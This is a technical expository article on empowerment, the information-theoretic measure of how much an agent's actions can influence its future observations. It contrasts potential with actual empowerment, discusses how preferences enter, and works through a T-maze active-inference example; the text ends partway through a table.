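# Empowerment as a measure of agency in artificial agents, and its relation to preferences

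## Empowerment and how it is calculated

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could influence what it later observes. An agent here is anything that observes and chooses actions, such as an animal, a robot or a program moving through a simulated maze. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of control, and some researchers now use it to measure agency.

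The definition contains no goals or preferences, so two robots with the same body in the same room get the same score, even if one strongly prefers to reach the charging point and the other is indifferent to where it ends up. This is unremarkable in a measure of control but harder to accept in a measure of agency, because philosophers such as Donald Davidson explain action by what the agent believes and desires. Whether a measure of agency should ignore what the agent wants depends in part on what exactly empowerment counts.

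### Agents, policies and preferences

An agent is usually modelled as interacting with the world in a loop. At each time step, it receives an observation through its sensors and picks an action. The action and the current state of the world determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, and the next state produces the next observation. For example, when someone uses a drinks machine with one button for coffee and one for tea, pressing a button is the action and the drink in the cup is the observation.

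A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. "Coffee before noon, tea afterwards" is a deterministic policy, and "toss a coin" is a random one. In active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty, a policy is instead a planned sequence of actions. For example, in *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise*, one candidate policy is to swirl the glass and then sniff, and another is to sniff and then sip.

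Preferences rank outcomes, and theorists represent them in several ways. A utility function gives every outcome a number, say 3 for coffee and 1 for tea. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives numerical rewards as it acts and learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In active inference, the agent has a prior distribution over its future observations and prefers those with high prior probability. The logarithm of that probability takes the place of a reward, as Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Inference*. For example, an agent with a prior of 0.9 for coffee and 0.1 for tea prefers coffee by log2 9, or about 3.2 bits. If the prior is 0.99 for coffee and 0.01 for tea, the difference is about 6.6 bits.

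### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone has observed it. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x).

If coffee and tea are equally likely, the entropy of the drink is 1 bit, which is the uncertainty that one yes-or-no answer removes. If tea comes out 99 times in 100, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, since a guess of tea will nearly always be right.

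Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and an observation O,

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A),

where H(O | A) is the uncertainty about the observation that remains once the action is known. Suppose a customer tosses a fair coin to choose a button. If the machine works, the drink is uncertain by 1 bit before the press and by nothing after it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the machine has jammed and pours tea whatever happens, the mutual information is zero. If bad wiring produces the wrong drink one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the press and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

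These figures depend on the customer as well as the machine. If a customer always presses "coffee", the mutual information is zero even when the machine works perfectly, because the drink never varies and there is no uncertainty to reduce. Channel capacity removes this dependence on the customer. It is the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions can achieve when the machine's probabilities p(o | a) of each observation given each action are held fixed. The working machine has a capacity of 1 bit, the badly wired one 0.53 bits and the jammed one zero.

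### The definition of empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, one of their two papers of 2005 on the idea, treated an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel of this sort. The agent's action is the signal that goes in, and its own later sensor reading is the signal that comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; O).

It is zero when nothing the agent does makes any difference to what it will sense. Since many effects take more than one step to appear, the general form replaces the single action with a sequence of n actions and reads the sensor after the last of them:

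E(n) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O after n steps).

Empowerment usually differs between starting states, so researchers calculate it separately for each one. They also choose the number of steps, n, called the horizon.

Two outcomes count as different only if the agent's sensors can distinguish them. Klyubin and colleagues gave the example of turning the page of a book with the left hand or the right. The two actions are equivalent if the reader observes only which page ends up open, but different if the reader also feels which hand moved. Similarly, a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but under the 2005 definition the patient has no control over that neuron if they never perceive any result of its firing.

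Mutual information is also symmetric, so it does not show whether an agent's actions caused its observations. If a person takes an umbrella whenever the forecast predicts rain, their actions share information with their later observations of rain, although umbrellas do not cause rain. To exclude such cases, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) cuts the link from sensors to actions and lets an independent random source choose the actions. Any information about the actions that then appears in the sensors must result from the agent's influence on the world. The paper compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is its body.

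Later papers have changed the details of the calculation. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) measures influence over future states instead of sensor readings, and replaces fixed sequences of actions with skills that respond to events along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also lets the agent react as it goes, and counts its influence over the whole path through the states. Every version takes the maximum over distributions the agent might never use, so many authors call the result potential empowerment, to distinguish it from actual empowerment, the influence an agent has under the policy it follows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising distribution as a device for scoring the state, not a model of what anyone will do. They also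 point out that the measure doesn't involve goals at all.

### Counting outcomes, with and without noise

In a deterministic world the formula reduces to a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, give the derivation. Every action has exactly one outcome, so no uncertainty about the outcome remains once the action is known, and H(O | A) is zero. The mutual information is then just H(O), the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is greatest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this by picking one action for each distinct outcome and choosing evenly among them. With N distinguishable outcomes,

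E = log2 N.

Two outcomes give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and each further bit doubles the number again.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) calculates empowerment for an agent on an infinite grid. The agent senses its own position, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to any of the four neighbouring cells. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 different cells, and its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number. This gives 2.32 bits for one step (5 cells), 3.70 bits for two (13 cells) and 5.93 bits for five (61 cells). There are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, but they lead to only 61 different cells, and additional ways of reaching the same cell don't increase empowerment.

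Adding a box that the agent cannot move to the grid lowers five-step empowerment near the box to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells, because the box gets in the agent's way. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about some 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. This gain disappears if the agent can push the box but has no sensor for it, and empowerment is then 5.93 bits everywhere on the grid.

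Noise lowers empowerment when it makes the outcomes of different actions overlap. The drinks machine that errs one time in ten has two buttons and two drinks, but its capacity is only 0.53 bits, equivalent to about 1.4 perfectly reliable options. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment in this sense as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states that an agent can bring about. Randomness that causes no overlap does not lower empowerment. If one button gives espresso or latte at random and the other gives green or black tea at random, each drink can come from only one button, so the capacity is still one bit.

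A lack of noise also causes a problem in continuous systems. When a simulated pendulum moves without randomness, even slightly different pushes leave it in different positions, so every push counts as a separate option. Jung and colleagues therefore add a small amount of random noise to such simulations, which limits how small a difference between outcomes can be and still count. As a result, an agent's score in a continuous world depends partly on the resolution the researcher chooses.

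### Why the calculation takes the maximum

A simpler measure would assume that the agent chooses evenly among its actions and would report the resulting mutual information. Jung and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has 100 actions. Actions 1 to 99 all lead to the same state, and action 100 leads to a different one. If the agent chooses evenly, it reaches the first state 99 times in 100, so the outcome is almost certain in advance and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, and equals 1.44 bits.) This is close to the score of zero that the agent would get if all 100 actions did the same thing, even though it can bring about either of two states with certainty. The channel capacity is 1 bit (0.69 nats), the value for two options.

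The maximisation gives the correct capacity because it shifts probability towards actions whose effects are distinctive. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from an even distribution over actions, measures how far each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome, raises the probability of the actions that differ most, and repeats until the result stops changing. With the 100 actions, one round is enough. The probability of action 100 rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and the other 99 share the remaining half.

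If a designer split one action into 99 by giving it 99 names, the even-choice figure would fall and the capacity would stay the same, although the agent could still do everything it could before. Longer horizons also create duplicates. Jung and colleagues describe a small world with three states and two actions, in which one state is a trap the agent can never leave. From a state where the two actions have distinct results, the effective number of options over one step is 2 on either measure. Over five steps there are 32 sequences of actions, many of which end in the trap. The effective number is then 1.14 under even choice and still 2 under the capacity.

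Another reason for taking the maximum is that empowerment describes a body in its environment before anyone has specified how the agent will behave, so the researcher has to supply a distribution over actions. Taking the maximum avoids favouring any particular behaviour. It also means that action 100 gets a weight of one half even if the agent strongly dislikes where it leads.

### From a measure of control to a measure of agency

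Klyubin and two colleagues wanted to replace hand-made utility functions, which designers of adaptive systems had to write for each task and adjust until the behaviour looked right. A similar problem seemed to arise in evolution, since death is a slow and wasteful way to eliminate bad behaviour from a population. They proposed that organisms might use a general-purpose utility that an individual could work out from its immediate surroundings and that would mean the same thing for every species.

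They arrived at a candidate by asking what several specific utilities had in common. More sugar around a bacterium, higher rank for a chimpanzee in its group and more money in a person's bank account all increase what that individual can do. Players of the board game Othello already used a version of this idea, called mobility, which means preferring the position with more legal moves, other things being equal. Counting moves is not enough outside the game, where different actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Channel capacity accounts for both complications. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) traces the idea further back, to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim that one should always act to increase the number of choices.

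An agent driven by empowerment goes where it has options, but empowerment gives it no reason to use them. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the penalty taker and so stands in the middle of the goal rather than running about between the posts. In an early demonstration, Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top and a controller that could push the cart left or right. The controller always chose the push that led to the state with the higher ten-step empowerment. Although nobody had given it the task, it balanced the pole upright, because a pole that has tipped too far will fall whatever the cart does.

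The paper summarizes its advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open," and proposes empowerment as a drive for an agent with no more specific goal. It acknowledges that if someone wanted the pole to drop to the right, empowerment would recommend the wrong state, though a convenient one to start from. The claim that empowerment helps with almost any task is a separate hypothesis, and the definition does not depend on it.

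The subtitle of their first paper calls empowerment "A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control", and the mathematics does measure control. Other papers connect empowerment to agency. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency as making a difference. A system has agency if it has at least two policies available and the channel from those policies to the future outside the system has a capacity above zero. The paper tests this definition on a system that changes over time but has only one action available. The system's empowerment is zero at every horizon tried, which is the right result because it cannot steer how it changes. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a study of AI assistants that help one person at another's expense, treats a fall in a person's empowerment as a loss of human agency.

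Wilson and colleagues, including Polani, argue at most length that empowerment measures agency. The difficulty is clearest in their paper because they also define agency. Their first criterion is intentionality, meaning that the agent's beliefs and desires ground its actions. Their score includes the agent's beliefs, since they calculate the channel using the agent's expectations about what its actions will do, but it includes none of the agent's desires.

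## Potential and actual empowerment

An agent's desires affect what it does, so one way to include them in the score is to use the agent's own action probabilities instead of maximising over possible action probabilities. The result, called actual empowerment, measures the same channel as potential empowerment, in the same unit, but it can fall to zero while potential empowerment stays high.

### The two definitions

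For an agent in state s, potential empowerment is the channel capacity defined earlier, the maximum of I(A; O | s) over all action distributions p(a). The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability π(a | s) that it will take each action there. Putting these probabilities in place of p(a) gives its actual empowerment:

E_act(π, s) = I(A; O | s), where A follows π(a | s).

Actual empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, because the agent's own policy is one of the distributions that the maximum ranges over. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls the actual quantity "on-policy empowerment" and points out that the two are equal when the policy achieves the channel's capacity. At a working drinks machine, only a customer who presses each button half the time reaches the capacity of 1 bit. A customer who presses "coffee" 90% of the time has an actual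 empowerment of 0.47 bits. At 99% the figure is 0.08 bits, and at 100% it is zero. Potential empowerment is 1 bit for all of these customers, since they use the same machine.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about the action that seeing the outcome removes:

I(A; O | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | O, s).

The subtracted term is never negative, so actual empowerment is at most H(A | s), the entropy of the agent's choice. Stronger preferences lower this limit by making the agent's choice probabilities favour one action more sharply. An agent whose next action is certain has zero actual empowerment in every environment, even if its other actions would have had large effects.

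In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used this link between predictability and low empowerment to train a coding assistant. They observe that programmers have low empowerment while writing boilerplate, the routine code that most programs need, because their actions are easy to predict. They trained the assistant to fill in text for as long as a language model can easily predict it, and to stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time. Low empowerment was a useful sign that the programmer had little to decide, even though they could still type anything.

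### Agents that react to what they observe

The formula for actual empowerment holds the state fixed, which matters when an agent's behaviour depends on its circumstances. A customer who follows the rule "coffee before noon, tea afterwards" has zero actual empowerment at every moment, because the time of day determines which button they press. A researcher who pooled a day's purchases, half of them made before noon, would instead find 1 bit of mutual information between the button and the drink. Belikov gives a similar warning about an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions carry a lot of information about which room it is in, but once the room is known, they carry almost none about where it will be next.

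When an agent acts over several steps, its actions also depend on observations that its earlier actions helped to produce. Researchers then replace mutual information with directed information, which counts only influence running forward in time from actions to outcomes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes a conservation law in which the information that actions and observations share is the sum of a part running from actions to observations and a part running the other way. If a fixed rule determines every action from earlier observations, the part running from actions to observations is zero at each step. A deterministic agent therefore has zero actual empowerment over any horizon, even if it reacts skilfully to what it observes.

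Abel and colleagues also give a definition of empowerment that covers both potential and actual empowerment. They take the maximum over a set of agents, where an agent is any rule for choosing actions from past experience. The result is potential empowerment if the set contains every such rule, and an agent's actual empowerment if the set contains only that agent. Adding agents to the set can never lower the maximum. Sets that reflect a robot's body or limited computing power fall between these two extremes. Choosing between potential and actual empowerment therefore means deciding which facts about an agent should limit the set. A missing arm plainly should, but it is less clear that a preference should.

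### Capdepuy's potential and actual information flow

Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), which Polani supervised at the University of Hertfordshire. Capdepuy calls empowerment "a potential quantity" because it is a capacity. It is the most information the agent could send into its future sensor readings with any controller, meaning whatever chooses its actions. The actual information flow is the amount the agent sends with the controller it has. Empowerment therefore doesn't depend on the controller's policy, but it does depend on the limits any controller must work within, which are the agent's body and the information available to it.

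Capdepuy wants a measure of potential empowerment because an agent has to be able to do whatever its survival requires. A bacterium that feeds on sugar but cannot detect it will lose out to one that can follow a trail of sugar, and no change of policy will make up for the missing sense. Potential empowerment measures this kind of precondition for successful behaviour, not whether the bacterium then behaves well.

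The thesis illustrates high empowerment with an agent that can jump to any of three positions on a line in a single step. Its potential empowerment is log2 3, or 1.58 bits, and it could reliably reach any one position. But if its task is to reach the middle and it always jumps there, its actual information flow is zero. If it jumped at random, its actual information flow would be the full 1.58 bits, but it would fail at the task two times in three.

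"Control" has two meanings, which Capdepuy relates to each other. In control theory, controlling a process can mean reducing its entropy, which makes the outcome more certain. Empowerment instead measures how much an agent could vary the outcome through its actions. For a channel that copies a binary input without error, both amounts are 1 bit. A sender who chooses inputs at random can transmit 1 bit, and a sender who always chooses the same input can reduce the output's entropy from 1 bit to zero. If noise flips a quarter of the inputs, the capacity falls to about 0.19 bits, and a sender can reduce the output's entropy by at most the same amount, from 1 bit to about 0.81.

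The customer who always presses "coffee" has zero actual empowerment but complete control of the drink in the control theorist's sense. A customer at a jammed machine that only pours tea also has zero actual empowerment, but has no control in the control theorist's sense. Potential empowerment distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 bit for the first customer and zero for the second.

### Being in control and exerting control

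Ji and colleagues explain the difference with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there is "being in control", because many trails lead down and the hiker could take any of them. A hiker who chooses a trail and walks down it is "actively exerting control". Ji and colleagues associate potential empowerment with being in control and "effective empowerment" with exerting it.

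Their definitions use skills in place of single actions. A skill, written z, is a setting that selects one way of behaving, such as "take the north trail", and the agent can still react to events while carrying it out. The outcome S₊ is the state at a random future time, with distant times less likely than near ones. For a policy π that takes the skill as an input, and a starting state s₀, effective empowerment is

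E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | s₀), with all skills equally likely.

Potential empowerment is the largest value that any such policy could achieve:

E_pot(s₀) = max over π of I(Z; S₊ | s₀).

Making the skills equally likely does not lower this maximum. If reaching it required the hiker to take the north trail twice as often as the south trail, the policy could assign twice as many skills to the north trail.

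Ji and colleagues also define a "potential empowerment policy", which has no skill input and treats the potential empowerment of each state it visits as a reward. On the hill, this policy climbs to the top. If it always takes the best available step, its actions are certain, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout, even though potential empowerment is its only reward. The same is true of the pole-balancing cart.

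Effective empowerment in this sense describes an agent's repertoire of behaviours, regardless of how often the agent uses each one. It is therefore not the mutual information between a single agent's choice of action and the result. Suppose four trails lead from the peak to four different valleys, and the hiker has a skill for each. Effective empowerment is 2 bits, because the formula gives each skill equal probability. If the hiker loves the north valley and always uses the skill that leads there, effective empowerment is still 2 bits, but the hiker's actual empowerment is zero.

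Effective empowerment had a different meaning in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which describes a method for training an AI assistant to increase a person's influence. There, it is the mutual information between the person's actions and later states, under the policies that the person and the assistant really follow. These amounts are added up over time, with less weight on later ones. The paper uses these policies partly because data from people's behaviour show what they do under their current policy, not what they could do under a better one. The paper also counts it as an advantage that the assistant helps people reach the states they want to reach instead of all possible states. But a person who always makes the same choice would score zero on this measure, as they would on actual empowerment.

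### True dynamics, beliefs and free choice

Wilson and colleagues add a second distinction, between objective and subjective empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities that actions lead to particular observations. Subjective empowerment uses the probabilities the agent believes, so it measures how much control the agent thinks it has. Combining this distinction with the one between potential and actual empowerment gives four quantities. Suppose a customer presses "coffee" 90% of the time on a drinks machine that works perfectly, but believes the machine pours the wrong drink one time in ten.

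| | Potential (best possible distribution over buttons) | Actual (90% coffee, 10% tea) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (the machine never errs) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Subjective (the customer believes it errs one time in ten) | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits |

Actual empowerment cannot exceed potential empowerment if both use the same probabilities for how the machine responds. But subjective actual empowerment, which is based on a person's beliefs, can exceed objective potential empowerment. Someone who believes that a jammed machine works and tosses a coin to choose a button has a subjective actual empowerment of 1 bit and an objective potential empowerment of zero.

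Wilson and colleagues distinguish potential from actual empowerment by the "free choice assumption", which is that the agent is free to adopt any distribution over its actions. They argue that this assumption fails once an agent has preferences or chooses its actions to optimise something, because fewer distributions are then available to it. They illustrate this with Polani's example of a footballer who has the ball in front of an open goal. The player has high potential empowerment over where the ball goes next, but the preference for scoring "leaves only one option", so actual empowerment is smaller.

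Suppose the player can reliably send the ball to any of eight places, one of which is the goal. Potential empowerment is then 3 bits. If the player shoots at the goal 93% of the time and sends the ball to each of the other seven places 1% of the time, actual empowerment is 0.56 bits. If the player always shoots at the goal, actual empowerment is zero.

Wilson and colleagues describe actual empowerment in words and give no separate formula, and their description allows two calculations. Suppose the player is equally happy to shoot into the left or right corner of the goal, and these count as different outcomes. If actual empowerment is the maximum mutual information between actions and outcomes over all action distributions that fit the player's preferences, it is 1 bit, because the player could choose evenly between the corners. If it is the mutual information under the policy the player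 follows, it is zero when the player always shoots left out of habit. The two calculations agree when one action is clearly best.

Ideally, Wilson and colleagues would measure "true empowerment", meaning what the agent can actually do. They say that an operational definition would have to account for both mistaken beliefs and preferences, and that they do not have one. Part of the difficulty is that "can" may mean that the agent would succeed if it tried, or that it might actually do so given what it wants. The footballer can pass sideways only in the first sense. An injury that left the player able to kick in only one direction would remove the ability itself. Actual empowerment is zero in both cases, so it is a poor guide to ability.

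Potential empowerment has the opposite weakness. A robot programmed to shoot no matter what happens gets the same 3 bits as the footballer, provided its leg could send the ball to the same eight places. Actual empowerment gives both zero. So neither measure can distinguish a player who shoots because they want to score from a robot that would shoot regardless.

Wilson and colleagues chose subjective potential empowerment for their experiment because they wanted to test the general claim that exploring an environment increases an agent's control over it. They considered actual empowerment too narrow for that purpose, though still useful for classifying agents. They note that an agent in their maze that loves cheese would always have an actual empowerment of zero.

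### Three ways to include preferences

Actual empowerment is one of three kinds of preference-weighted empowerment. It brings in preferences through the policy, by changing the probabilities of the agent's actions. Another kind changes which outcomes count, and the third uses a family of goals that the agent might pursue.

Wilson and colleagues propose calculating empowerment only over the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. Suppose a machine has four buttons, for coffee or tea in a red or a blue cup. The machine gives a customer 2 bits of potential empowerment, but the restricted score is 1 bit if the customer cares about the drink and not the cup. The score stays at 1 bit however strongly the customer prefers coffee, because the calculation still takes the maximum over action distributions and counts tea as a possible outcome.

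Given a family of goals, the calculation covers what would happen if the agent pursued each one. One such measure, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare with empowerment, combines the agent's capability for each goal, meaning the probability that it would attain the goal if it tried. If a customer could get either coffee or tea by trying for it, the measure counts both, even if the customer only ever wants coffee. This requires the family to include goals that the agent does not hold. If coffee were the only goal in the family, the measure would be log2 1 = 0 because of the researcher's choice of goals, not the strength of the customer's preference.

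Of the three approaches, only weighting through the policy gives a strongly motivated agent a score of zero because of its motivation. Mutual information requires variation in the agent's actions, and a strong enough preference removes that variation. The other two approaches introduce variation by considering actions the agent would never choose or goals it does not have.

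## The maze agent with three options and a score of zero

The remark that a cheese-loving agent would always have zero actual empowerment comes from an experiment with a simulated maze small enough to work out every score by hand. At one point the agent can choose between cheese, a sign and an electric shock, but its actual empowerment is still zero.

### The task

The T-maze is a standard test of whether an agent will look for information before it acts. The agent starts where the arms of a T meet. One side arm contains a reward, and a cue at the bottom of the T shows which one. As *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* explains, an agent that values information inspects the cue first, while a purely goal-directed agent goes straight to one of the side arms.

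In Wilson and colleagues' version, the agent has three actions: Left, Right and Cue. It can make four observations: cheese, a shock, and, at the cue, a sign pointing left or a sign pointing right. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, the shock is in the other, and the sign always points to the cheese. Once the agent enters an arm, it is trapped there and keeps observing the same thing whatever it does. The agent likes cheese, dislikes shocks and has two moves, so its best plan is to read the sign and then go to the cheese.

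The agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't visit the cue to help it find the cheese on its second move. It will go to the cue only if the visit is worthwhile in itself.

### Why the agent visits the cue first

Active inference agents compare policies by their expected free energy, G, and favour policies with a low value. Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, a guide to a software library for such agents, write it as

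G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log prior probability of the observations).

Information gain is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the hidden state of the world. The other term is higher when the agent expects observations it prefers. Both terms have a minus sign, so a policy can have a low G by being informative, by leading to preferred observations, or both.

Suppose the agent's log preferences are 1 for cheese, 0 for either sign and −1 for a shock. The left and right arms each give cheese or a shock with equal probability, so their average preference is 0, the same as the cue's. The options differ only in how much information they provide, which Wilson and colleagues calculate as 1 bit for Cue, because it reveals which of two equally likely hidden states is the true one, and zero for Left and Right. The agent therefore goes to the cue, which scores 1 bit higher,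 or 0.69 in the natural-log units of the preferences. Preferences of 10 for cheese and −10 for a shock would give the same result, since they also average zero.

The result can change if the agent likes cheese more than it dislikes shocks. With preferences of 1 for cheese and −0.5 for a shock, an arm is worth 0.25 on average, and the agent still visits the cue. If both preferences are three times as strong, an arm is worth 0.75, and the agent chooses an arm because this exceeds the 0.69 for information. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* similarly describes the balance between exploiting and exploring as depending on the precision of the agent's preferences and on how uncertain it is. An agent that planned two steps ahead, and anticipated how it would react to the sign, would still visit the cue in this example, because it could then be sure of the cheese.

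The advantage of the cue also depends on how the researcher models the arms. In Wilson and colleagues' model, cheese and a shock are equally likely in an arm, and finding either reveals nothing about the hidden state. Heins's *Active Inference Demo* walks through a widely used version of the maze in which the hidden state is the location of the reward, and the outcome in an arm indicates it correctly 98% of the time. Entering an arm then provides 0.86 bits of information, only 0.14 bits less than the cue. In the recorded run, the agent still went to the cue first, then moved to the rewarded arm and stayed there.

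A larger experiment shows how much the information term matters. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) ran five kinds of agent through a T-maze 200 times each. The three kinds with an information-seeking term visited the cue every time and always found the reward. The two kinds without one never visited the cue, and found the reward in 48% and 52% of runs. These agents also had a preference for the reward, but their planning could not account for how the cue would help them find it.

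### Potential empowerment at each stage

At the start, Left and Right are equivalent as far as the agent can tell, since each gives cheese or a shock with equal probability. Cue gives one of two signs, also with equal probability. Whichever action the agent takes, 1 bit of uncertainty about the observation remains, so H(O | A) = 1. If the agent chooses Cue with probability q, the total uncertainty about the observation is 1 + h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. The mutual information is therefore

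I(A; O) = 1 + h(q) − 1 = h(q).

This is greatest when q is one half, which gives a potential empowerment of 1 bit. How the agent divides the other half between Left and Right makes no difference, because its three actions give it only two distinguishable options.

Suppose the agent goes to the cue and the sign points right. Going right will produce cheese, going left will produce a shock, and choosing Cue again will produce the same sign. Each of the three actions has a different, certain result, so potential empowerment rises to log2 3, or 1.585 bits. If the agent had entered an arm instead, all three actions would have the same result and its potential empowerment would be log2 1, or zero.

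Wilson and colleagues call these three scores intermediate, high and low agency, and recommend different ways of governing AI systems at each level. They conclude that exploration increases empowerment. They also point out that an agent needs some empowerment to explore, because a trapped agent can't do anything to learn more.

The cheese doesn't move, so the rise from 1 bit to 1.585 bits comes entirely from what the agent learns. An observer who already knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.585 bits from the start. The rise also depends on what the agent observes. In Heins's version of the maze, the agent observes its position, its reward and the cue separately, giving 24 possible combinations. Each of its four moves leads to a different position, so its potential empowerment is already at the maximum of 2 bits before it reads the cue. Wilson and colleagues built their smaller maze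 for this reason, and to simplify the calculation. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that exploration can increase empowerment, but weak evidence that it generally does.

### Where the zero comes from

Actual empowerment depends on the agent's own policy. Wilson and colleagues' cheese-loving agent chooses Cue and then goes to the cheese. At each stage it takes one action with probability 1, so the entropy of its choice, H(A), is zero. The mutual information can't exceed H(A), so it is also zero.

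Calculating from the observations also gives zero. At the start, someone who knows the agent's policy expects it to choose Cue but doesn't know which sign it will see. Learning that the agent chose Cue leaves this 1 bit of uncertainty unchanged, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0. Once the agent has read the sign, the same person is certain that it will observe cheese next. Learning the action then has no uncertainty to remove, so the result is 0 − 0 = 0.

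| Stage | What the agent does | Potential empowerment | Actual empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Goes to the cue | 1 bit | 0 |
| At the cue, having read the sign | Goes to the cheese | 1.585 bits | 0 |
| In the arm with the cheese | Makes no difference | 0 | 0 |

An agent that skipped the cue and went straight to an arm would also score zero, even if it tossed a coin to choose between Left and Right, because both actions have the same probabilities of cheese and shock.

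The score of zero also doesn't reflect how well the agent performs. Nuijten and colleagues programmed their own agents to take the action with the highest probability, so each choice is predictable from the agent's beliefs. Actual empowerment was therefore zero for the agent that found the reward every time and for the agents that found it about half the time.

Information does pass from the maze to the cheese-loving agent. The sign is equally likely to point left or right, and it determines which arm the agent enters, so 1 bit passes from the agent's observations to its actions. Abel and colleagues call this influence of observations on actions plasticity. They suggest that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. The cheese-loving agent meets this condition if "empowerment" means potential empowerment, but not if it means actual empowerment.

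Abel and colleagues also prove that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, meaning one where each history of actions and observations leads to one fixed observation. This holds even though an agent can learn a great deal from a predictable environment. They explain that such an environment could not have unfolded differently, so the agent has no alternative observations to respond to. Agent and environment have interchangeable roles in their mathematics, so this result is the counterpart of the maze agent's zero, the score a deterministic agent gets for actual empowerment.

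### Three ways to score zero

An agent can have zero actual empowerment because it has only one action, so its choice has no entropy. One example is the single-action system in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, which changes over time but cannot steer.

An agent with many actions also scores zero if they all have the same effect. The maze agent is in this situation when it is in an arm. If it moved at random, the entropy of its choices would be 1.585 bits, but its actions could not be inferred from its observations. For this reason, Jung and colleagues call states that an agent can never leave "dead".

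This kind of zero is easy to miss when something else in the environment is changing. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* describes a system in which an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect, so the correct score is zero. A researcher who mistook the schedule for the agent's action would calculate 1 bit of empowerment, much as someone might think they were controlling a lamp that was on a timer.

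The cheese-loving agent at the cue scores zero for a different reason. It has three actions with three different effects, but it only ever takes one of them.

| Situation | Potential empowerment | Actual empowerment | What could raise actual empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one action exists | 0 | 0 | A new action with a different effect |
| All actions have the same effect (in an arm) | 0 | 0 | A change to the maze |
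| Actions differ, but the agent always takes the same one (at the cue) | 1.585 bits | 0 | Weaker preferences or less consistent choices |

Potential empowerment distinguishes the agent at the cue from the other two cases, but a researcher has to count the available actions to tell those two apart. Mutual information depends on how much the agent's actions vary, so it can't establish on its own whether the agent at the cue lacks causal influence over what it observes.

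When the maze agent enters the arm with the cheese, its potential empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to zero, because it could reach any of three outcomes before the move and can reach only one afterwards. Its actual empowerment is zero both before and after, so a researcher who recorded only that score would not notice that the agent could no longer reach the other two outcomes.

### How the score falls as preferences get stronger

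So far the agent has followed its preferences without error. Many models of choice instead give every action some probability and make better actions more likely. The library that Nehrer and colleagues describe uses a softmax function, which makes the probability of each policy proportional to exp(−γG). A higher γ makes the choice less random. The agent then samples an action, which is useful for modelling people and animals because they don't always do the same thing in the same situation.

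The following calculation is an illustration and not a result from Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the agent has read the sign, and give cheese a utility of 1, the sign a utility of 0 and the shock a utility of −1. The agent chooses action a, which leads to an outcome with utility u(a), with probability

p(a) = exp(b · u(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(b · u) over the three actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number b is the preference strength. At b = 0 the agent is indifferent and all three actions are equally likely. As b increases, the agent chooses cheese more and more reliably.

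Each action always produces the same outcome, and no two actions share one, so the observation shows which action the agent took. Actual empowerment therefore equals the entropy of the agent's choice, H(A).

| Preference strength, b | Cheese | Sign | Shock | Actual empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.585 bits |
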